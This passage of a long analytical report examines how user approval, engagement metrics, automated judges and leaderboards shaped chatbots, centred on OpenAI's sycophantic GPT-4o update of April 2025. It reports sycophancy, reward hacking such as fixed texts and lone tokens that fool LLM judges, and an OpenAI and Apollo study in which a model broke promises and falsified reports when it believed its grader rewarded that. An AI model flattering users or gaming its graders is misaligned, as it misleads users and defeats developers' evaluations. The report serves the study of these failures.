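Meta designed the chatbots, chose the metrics, ran the tests and wrote the account, and nobody outside the company can repeat the A/B tests. Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Nie and colleagues write that unnecessary refusals on user traffic fell from over 20 per cent to under 5, but their appendix gives 48.8 per cent for V9 and 20.4 for V15. They also describe a jump in emoji use in V11 and V12, which they later corrected. In the appendix, however, 15.9 and 16.7 per cent of those versions' replies contain emojis, compared with 27.8 per cent for V1, and there are no figures after V12. Different sets of prompts might explain both discrepancies.

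The appendix also stops reporting several other measures early, including positive sentiment and broken instructions after V8, so readers can't tell whether either changed with the large engagement gains of V11, V13 and V14. Scores on one programming benchmark fell from 70.0 per cent in V8 to 55.8 per cent in V14. That may matter little for a character chatbot, but it shows that engagement can rise while an ability declines.

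Even this much detail is unusual. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that companion platforms rarely disclose the rewards they train on, and that disclosed rewards often fail to predict how a chatbot behaves in use. It applies inverse reinforcement learning to real conversations to estimate the reward that would best explain each platform's replies to vulnerable users. Auditors can use this method without the company's cooperation if users share their transcripts. However, an estimated reward describes how a chatbot tends to respond, and the company could have produced the same behaviour by training for something quite different.

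## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update had done well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test. Three days later the company began withdrawing it because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the update and decided to release it.

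### How the update reached users

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each update, engineers usually test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it. The April changes included fresher data, better use of memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

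Changes that each pass testing on their own can still cause a failure when combined. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering reply, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points for flattery. The net effect of flattery on the reward is −0.6 points with one change, −0.2 with two and +0.2 with all three. Reinforcement learning would therefore discourage flattery in every test of a single change but encourage it in the combined model.

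OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". In the A/B test, the company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

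The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. The company therefore had to weigh good results against a few people's impressions. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

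By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI says it monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the approval metrics ever became unfavourable.

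### HH and GG

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that engineers had built many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

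A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. After the launch, one user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and HH replied that it "has potential".

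OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The chief executive, Sam Altman, called the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying" and blamed more than one recent update.

The two accounts differ on several points:

| Point | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Basis for the newspaper's version |
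|---|---|---|---|
| What testers noticed | The model felt slightly off, and hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Staff discussed HH's sycophancy in a dedicated channel | Unnamed employees |
| What the A/B test showed | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred HH and returned to it more often | Four unnamed employees |
| Main cause | Several changes in combination | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked | No source given |
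| The restored version | "More balanced" | Also sycophantic | Altman's public post |
| Announcement | OpenAI did not proactively announce the update | Altman announced it on the day of release | Altman's public post |

The disagreement about the testers matters most because, if staff had named the problem before the launch, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, which is harder to excuse than overruling a vague unease. Both versions could be true if staff discussed the problem outside formal testing, and OpenAI acknowledges that they had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. Outsiders can't settle the point without named sources or the messages themselves.

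In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But the employees' claim about daily returns suggests that HH won on return visits as well as on immediate preference. Neither account gives the length of the A/B test, so people might have tired of HH later. If they don't tire of flattery, rewarding longer-term approval won't remove it.

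### Approval as both reward and gate

OpenAI used thumbs-up feedback to help train the April model and then to help decide whether to release it. A candidate that had learnt to flatter therefore had an advantage both in training and in the comparison between finalists. Meta's test of the chatbot it had trained on heart reactions had the same weakness.

The testers' impressions were weaker evidence in one sense, because they came from a few people and could not be quantified. But OpenAI had not trained the model to please those testers, so their impressions could still distinguish a good model from a flattering one.

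Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 20 per cent of candidates are sycophantic. Suppose also that, because all the candidates have trained on approval, 90 per cent of the sound ones and 95 per cent of the sycophantic ones win their A/B tests. A win then raises the probability that a candidate is sycophantic from 20 to 21 per cent. Finally, suppose testers find 60 per cent of sycophantic candidates and 20 per cent of sound ones slightly off. If they find a winning candidate slightly off, the probability that it is sycophantic rises from 21 to 44 per cent.

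The weight OpenAI should have given its testers' unease depends on how often they had objected to models that turned out fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. Some of them were mainly concerned about the change in tone and style. If they disliked every change of tone, their objection carried little information and seems prescient only because this update turned out badly.

### Was the fault only a missing test?

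Using thumbs-up data may still have been reasonable. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and discarding that information would make a chatbot worse. On this view, the company's mistake was having no test for a well-known side effect. Adler, drawing on his past work in safety at OpenAI, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and such an evaluation would probably have detected behaviour that users noticed within two days.

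The sycophancy of GG, the March version, offers some support for this view. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward only in April, that reward can't explain it. However, GG may have been trained on user approval in another way. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting, cites unnamed people involved in the training who said researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The report doesn't date those updates. OpenAI's first statement also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down as signals it uses to shape its models in general, without presenting them as new.

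Adler doubts that a test would have been enough and asks what it would have shown. The simulated-user experiments by Williams and colleagues give a reason for that doubt, because their models scored normally on standard sycophancy tests while manipulating a small minority of users. A developer also has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. Sycophancy was an obvious failure to test for by 2025, but Meta's needless goodbyes were not. If a test is used only as a gate, training still rewards flattery, so each new candidate model is likely to have the same problem, perhaps in a form that the test misses.

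Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The lack of a sycophancy test was also a fault, because one would probably have stopped HH. But Willison's criticism applies more widely, because people talking freely to a model can notice problems that nobody has yet written a test for.

OpenAI accepted both criticisms. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it might let volunteers try some models before release. These commitments don't specify how strong a tester's objection must be or who decides, so a future team could still judge that slight unease is not enough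 to block a launch.

### The sycophancy score in GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with its next major model that August, describes how OpenAI scored each of its models' replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real traffic. OpenAI also used this score as a reward in training.

On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests of the fast version, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies and found sycophancy 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. The fast version's offline score was 64 per cent lower than GPT-4o's, so it predicted the size of the online change fairly well.

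This A/B test improved on the one in April by measuring the behaviour itself rather than whether users liked the result. But the system card gives only the relative fall online, not the rate for either model. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used separate scorers for the reward and the evaluation. If it used the same one, or if the two shared blind spots, GPT-5 may have learnt partly to avoid what the scorer classified as flattery.

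*GPT-5s Are Alive* makes a similar criticism. It calls the reduction in blatant flattery a large short-term improvement, but warns that training against one measured behaviour can teach a model to do it less noticeably. The counsellor experiment by Baldo and colleagues, in which retraining a reward model replaced old habits with new ones, suggests the concern is realistic. OpenAI's figures can't show whether this happened, because both the offline and online measurements would also fall if the flattery had only become subtler.

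Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. If this report is accurate, OpenAI was again pursuing the kind of metric on which HH had done well, though it could now weigh that metric against a direct measure of sycophancy.

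OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and gave declining traffic as the reason. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

### Emotional reliance in later system cards

OpenAI's published measurements then focused more on users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The company created new evaluation sets for it, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. By 2026, OpenAI was testing this with simulated conversations in which one model plays a difficult user over many messages. It reports the share of the chatbot's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies.

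The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, include these simulations but no sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy but does allow a comparison across recent versions. The table gives the share of replies that broke the policies. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

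| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 3.5% | 8.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol broke the self-harm policy three times as often as the June update, a statistically significant difference. Violations also rose for emotional reliance, but not significantly. OpenAI released the model anyway, because its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, emotional reliance or mental health.

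In August 2026, as in April 2025, OpenAI gave good results from real users more weight than a warning from another source. The August decision is easier to defend, because the online experiments looked directly for the harmful behaviour and the simulations exaggerate how often it occurs. But rare harms are hard to detect online. If a bad reply occurs once in 100,000 replies and a new model doubles that rate, a test needs about 2.4 million graded replies from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. OpenAI doesn't say how many replies it checked. In both the May and August cards, it says it will investigate why its offline and online results disagree.

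OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three kinds of simulation: mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also now requires models of this class to pass alignment evaluations before its own staff can use them widely. The company had no gates of this kind on model behaviour in April 2025. However, the alignment tests described in the card mainly concern whether a model breaks restrictions, takes unauthorised actions or deceives users about its work.

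Measuring emotional reliance is also a poor substitute for measuring sycophancy, because a chatbot could discourage people from depending on it and still praise every business plan they show it. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, and its testers may now be able to stop a launch because of it. But the 2026 cards don't give a sycophancy score to compare with GPT-5's, or a level of emotional reliance that would block a release.

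## Automated judges and leaderboards as gates

OpenAI relied on its own users' ratings when it launched the April 2025 update. Developers also choose between models using scores from language models that grade replies and from public leaderboards where strangers vote. When these scores decide which model is released, they can shape chatbots even if nobody trains on them.

### Where the scores come from

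A language-model judge is a chatbot with instructions to grade. It reads a prompt and either scores one reply or picks the better of two. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, asks people instead. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then gives each model a rating R that best fits all the votes, using

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

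This is the usual formula for preference-based reward models on a different scale. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of votes, ignoring ties. Unlike a plain win rate, the rating accounts for how strong a model's opponents were.

Both methods became credible because they agreed with experts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared LLM judges with 58 experts and thousands of Arena users. Strong judges agreed with people over 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues, who run the Arena, reported in 2024 that its voters agreed with experts on 72 to 83 per cent of comparisons. These figures describe replies from the models of the time, which nobody had built to please those judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also points out that the early studies do not establish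 that smaller models, which people run on their own machines, judge equally well.

### Length and style

The 2023 study also found that judges could prefer padding. The researchers took 23 replies that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version in 91 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 in 9 per cent. When the researchers swapped the order of the replies, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65 per cent of cases. A developer can deal with order by running each comparison both ways, but length is harder to handle because longer replies are often better.

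In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues measured how reply length affects scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with a baseline model's replies. They told the baseline model to be brief or wordy. Its win rate against its own normal replies was 22.9 per cent when brief and 64.3 per cent when wordy. They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict partly from the difference in length, and calculated what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6 per cent and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

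Human voters also respond to style. In 2024 the Arena's operators added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to their rating formula, and length had by far the largest effect. Such a correction can remove too much: if a long reply wins because it contains more useful information, removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for that information. The correction also doesn't adjust for style features left out of the formula.

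### Replies that win without an answer

The length correction did not stop a much cruder exploit. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same fixed text in response to every prompt. The text answered none of the prompts but interfered with how the judge read the comparison. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval and scored 9.55 out of 10 on another benchmark. Anyone who read a single reply would have noticed, but a team that reads only the scores is more likely to miss it, and a quick check of the replies might not catch a less obvious version.

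Training can expose such weaknesses even when no one is looking for them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on reasoning problems, with a language model checking each answer against the correct one. The trained model's replies shrank to a generic opening phrase with no solution, but the judge often marked them correct. The researchers found that many judges, including leading commercial models, sometimes accepted such phrases or even a lone punctuation mark. Training a judge on truncated replies labelled as wrong largely removed this flaw.

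In *Better Call Reward*, a small study of legal reasoning, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested several separate warning scores that a developer might use to catch this kind of failure. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 7.2 per cent. The share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent.

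Of the roughly 35 questions the model still answered, it got 65.7 per cent right, so it had not clearly become worse at law. The training setup cut replies off at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the reward kept rising with length beyond that point. Replies grew until they reached the limit, so the answer, which was supposed to come last, often never appeared. Sahoo and Shenk did not test the trained model with a higher limit, so it is unclear whether the model learnt to avoid answering or was cut off before it could.

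Their main warning score, which runs from 0 to 1, was meant to measure how lawyerly a reply looks, regardless of whether it is correct. The score was not used in training, yet it rose from 0.836 to 0.982 along with the reward, because it used the same three features as the reward and depended almost entirely on length. The untrained model already scored high, so a developer would have struggled to choose an alarm threshold. Another check tested whether citations had a plausible form, and every case name the researchers extracted from the trained model's replies in one test set passed. Only looking the cases up in a database could have shown whether they existed. Counting how many replies contained an answer would have exposed the collapse immediately.

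### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard of human votes is harder to game with an empty reply, but a company can still gain an advantage by entering many models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records covering 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies privately tested many unreleased variants and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They began investigating after the site seemed to show one of those models less often than its rivals.

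Luck alone inflates the highest rating among many variants. With *v* votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√*v* points, or 7.8 points for 2,000 votes. If a company entered 27 identical models with 2,000 votes each, the highest rating would be roughly 15 points too high.

In a published reply, the operators of the site, now called Arena, estimate a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and say it disappears as new votes come in. They also object, fairly, that Singh and colleagues' figure of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. However, if the site pools old and new votes, the bias fades only gradually. In the example above, another 2,000 votes would halve it to about 8 points.

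New votes also correct only the part of the gain that was luck. When variants really differ, the company picks the one voters like best, and that advantage lasts. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. That is true if voters prefer the replies that serve users best, but they can also favor a variant because its replies are charming. Willison quotes a statement from the operators that describes the Llama 4 model Meta first listed as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta released a different version to the public. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they tightened their own rules.

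The two sides also disagree about access to data:

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | An undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies | A policy public since March 2024 and open to every provider |
| Share of data going to open models | 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones | 40.9% for open models of both kinds |
| Benefit of training on Arena data | Win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | The benchmark has 500 fixed prompts and an automated judge, so it says little about human votes |

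Despite the dispute, the two sides' figures for open models are close. Singh and colleagues' two shares add up to 38.6 per cent, and Arena's figure is 40.9 per cent. Arena is also right that the training experiment didn't measure votes, but the experiment does show that training on Arena prompts can greatly improve a model's score on similar prompts. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

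Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of the models that remain. The rating formula uses shared opponents to compare models that were never matched directly, and these comparisons become less reliable when the site drops opponents while the prompts keep changing.

### The Arena in late 2026

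Arena has adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended, but not the main ones. The table compares their proposals with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation from 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Providers see the scores of unreleased models privately and may withdraw the models |
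| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Providers may test several, and the policy gives no number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena reserves the right to retire models and sets no shares |
| Show models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list exists |

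Other rules address the Llama 4 problem. A company that gets a listed score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs. Pre-release ratings stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 version of the policy, already had these rules. It also said that new and leading models might appear more often, which the current version doesn't say.

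Companies still use Arena's site to choose between candidate models. Arena tells visitors that their votes on models with code names can "directly influence which models move forward". It also shares conversations from these tests with the companies to help them improve their models. The same voters can therefore help shape a model, help select it and then contribute to its public rating.

Small gains can change a model's rank because the top models are so close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points in the week to 22 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, and the tenth model had 1,501. The leader would win only about 53 per cent of votes against Claude Fable 5.2 under the rating formula. Arena itself estimates that 50 private tests add 11 points, which would lift the tenth model to fourth. IT之家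 notes that the ratings reflect preference rather than ability and that models within the margin of error are tied, so a company that treats a higher place as proof of a better model is often acting on noise.

### Calibrating a judge

Developers can check an automated judge against a better source. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a procedure that builds on the surrogate index, the method that predicted subscribers' long-term value from early signals. The judge's score S is the early signal, and an expert's score Y is the outcome.

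The developer has every candidate model reply to the same prompts, and a low-cost judge scores all the replies. Experts then score a small random share of the current model's replies, perhaps 5 per cent. The developer uses these expert scores to fit a calibration function f that estimates the expert score from the judge score. If experts give an average of 0.7 to replies that the judge scores at 0.9, then f(0.9) = 0.7. In the simplest version, f never decreases as the judge score rises. A second version also uses the length of the reply, so that f can discount padding.

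The average of f over a model's replies estimates the average score the experts would have given them. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in f, so the procedure refits f on many random resamples of the data and corrects for f's average error on the labelled replies.

Before trusting the estimate for a new model, the developer asks experts to score some of that model's replies too. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200. For each reply, the residual is the expert score minus the calibrated judge score, and by definition

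true average − estimated average = average residual.

If the average residual differs significantly from zero, the calibration doesn't hold for that model, and the developer must recalibrate with the new labels or refuse to report a score. Requiring a zero average residual is a weaker condition than the Prentice criterion, and developers can test it directly, unlike the assumptions behind the surrogate index.

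Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 Arena prompts with five chatbot configurations, one of which was instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 stood in for the expert, so the benchmark tests how well a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's. It cannot reveal biases the two OpenAI models share.

| Measure | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
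| Pairs of models in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Typical error in a model's average (0 to 1 scale) | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contained the true average | 0% | about 95% |

Calibration improved the ranking only a little, partly because raw scores already ranked the models well. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful configuration, which was easy to place last. If both methods always got those four right, calibration raised accuracy on the other six from about 85 to about 91 per cent. Calibration helps more when a gate uses a fixed threshold, because the gate depends on an accurate average and the raw scores' intervals never contained the true value.

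The residual check also worked in the main test. Three new configurations passed, while the unhelpful one failed with an average residual of −0.31, meaning even the calibrated judge greatly overrated it. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065, so a developer shouldn't let a model judge itself without this check.

With 5 per cent of the current model's replies labelled, the method ordered 99 per cent of pairs correctly at a cost of $4.05, against $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. These costs leave out the checks on new models. At the same price per label, 200 labels for each of four new models would add $1.76, making the method about nine times cheaper than GPT-5 rather than fourteen. Replies from the new models are necessary. When the researchers reweighted the current model's old replies instead, they ordered only 47 per cent of pairs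 correctly, because the current model rarely wrote the kinds of reply that the new ones did.

### What a zero average residual can hide

An average residual of zero can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half of a chatbot's letters for tenants concern simple repairs and half concern disputed points of law. If the calibrated judge underrates the repair letters by 0.1 and overrates the legal letters by 0.1, the model passes, even though the legal letters are worse than their scores indicate. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking residuals separately by group and by range of the judge's score. A check by score range would miss this problem if both kinds of letter received similar scores.

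A small sample can also miss a real error. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 residuals has a standard error of 0.02. A judge that overrated the new model by 0.04 would then pass about half the time, even though the gap between two good candidates may be smaller than 0.04. Rare failures are even harder to catch.

A pass applies only to the model that the experts examined, so it no longer holds if the developer then trains against the calibrated judge. Landesberg and Narayan also do not specify who the experts should be. If a confident tone sways the experts, a zero residual means only that the judge reproduces their mistake.

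### Models that respond to what they think the grader rewards

Expert labels also assume that a model behaves during a test as it does elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined whether training makes a model depend more on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request and gave an even number.

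Such cases are hard to interpret, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever the two want the same thing. Stating a conflict in the prompt doesn't settle the matter either, since some models recognise the test and choose whatever they think will look good. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy of a model learnt that the grader rewards a certain feature while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. A second copy learnt the reverse. The measure is

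grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite.

A positive gap means that the model's choices favour the grader. The researchers first used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. That run trained the model's capabilities without any safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew during the run. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

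The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it didn't. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

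Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known habits. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on programming tests raised its average grader gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's gap only from 2 to 15 points. The method also failed to clearly identify the known preference of a model trained to please users. That model still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the training had not worked well.

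The main result comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints were unfinished models. Safety training might reduce the effect, or it might teach a model what safety graders reward. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second possibility, but this experiment doesn't test it.

The late checkpoint would score very well at a release gate if it believed the gate rewarded honesty. Its replies in the test would be honest, so experts who read them would agree with the judge, and the average residual would be close to zero. To find the problem, a developer would have to examine the model's behaviour when it believes that the grader rewards something else or that nobody is grading it.

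## Whether approval and engagement track users' interests

The last question is whether what people like, or come back to, is good for them. Meta's odds ratios don't answer it, because they relate hearts only to retention. Answering it requires a measure of users' interests that doesn't depend on their approval. Researchers have looked for one in transcripts of real conversations and in experiments lasting up to a month.

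### Disempowering conversations and their ratings

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgements and actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone.

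A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of distortion. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Distortion of | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot on moral questions | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
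| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. These rates are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human grader's, but a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

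A conversation can also have disempowerment potential without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor's appointment has this potential too, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The researchers found signs of actual distortion much less often. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

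Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and the pattern held across topics.

This shows that thumbs-up data does not alert a developer to these conversations. It doesn't establish that people like being disempowered, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Someone who asks for a complete script for a difficult message may simply be pleased to get a good one.

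Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues infer that people can come to believe falsehoods without noticing. Part of the contrast, however, comes from how the model classified conversations. It identified actions against users' values largely by expressions of regret, and false beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Users who express regret will tend to give a thumbs-down, while those who make such appreciative remarks will tend to give a thumbs-up. Even so, a developer who trains on these ratings would count a user's adoption of a false belief as a success.

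Severe reality distortion is so rare that its effect on approval would barely show up in an A/B test. Even if it raised a conversation's chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only 0.04 points. Training could still reinforce the behaviour if the model learnt to recognise the users who reward it, as Williams and colleagues' models did.

### What a reward model selects

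Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the reward model's scores for best-of-*n* selection. As *n* increased, the share of disempowering replies changed little.

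This result is better than expected from the thumbs-up data, but selecting with this reward model still doesn't remove the behaviour. Best-of-32 is light selection, at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence, so reinforcement learning could have a different effect. The prompts were also artificial.

The model that graded replies as disempowering or not also made errors, which could have hidden a real preference. It sometimes gave identical advice opposite grades because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues want reward models that score empowerment explicitly. If a developer used this grader to do that, the chatbot could learn to add such a phrase without changing its advice.

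### Advice about a quarrel

Experiments can show what a different reply would have done. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of reply. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

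The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed the average rating on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
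| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

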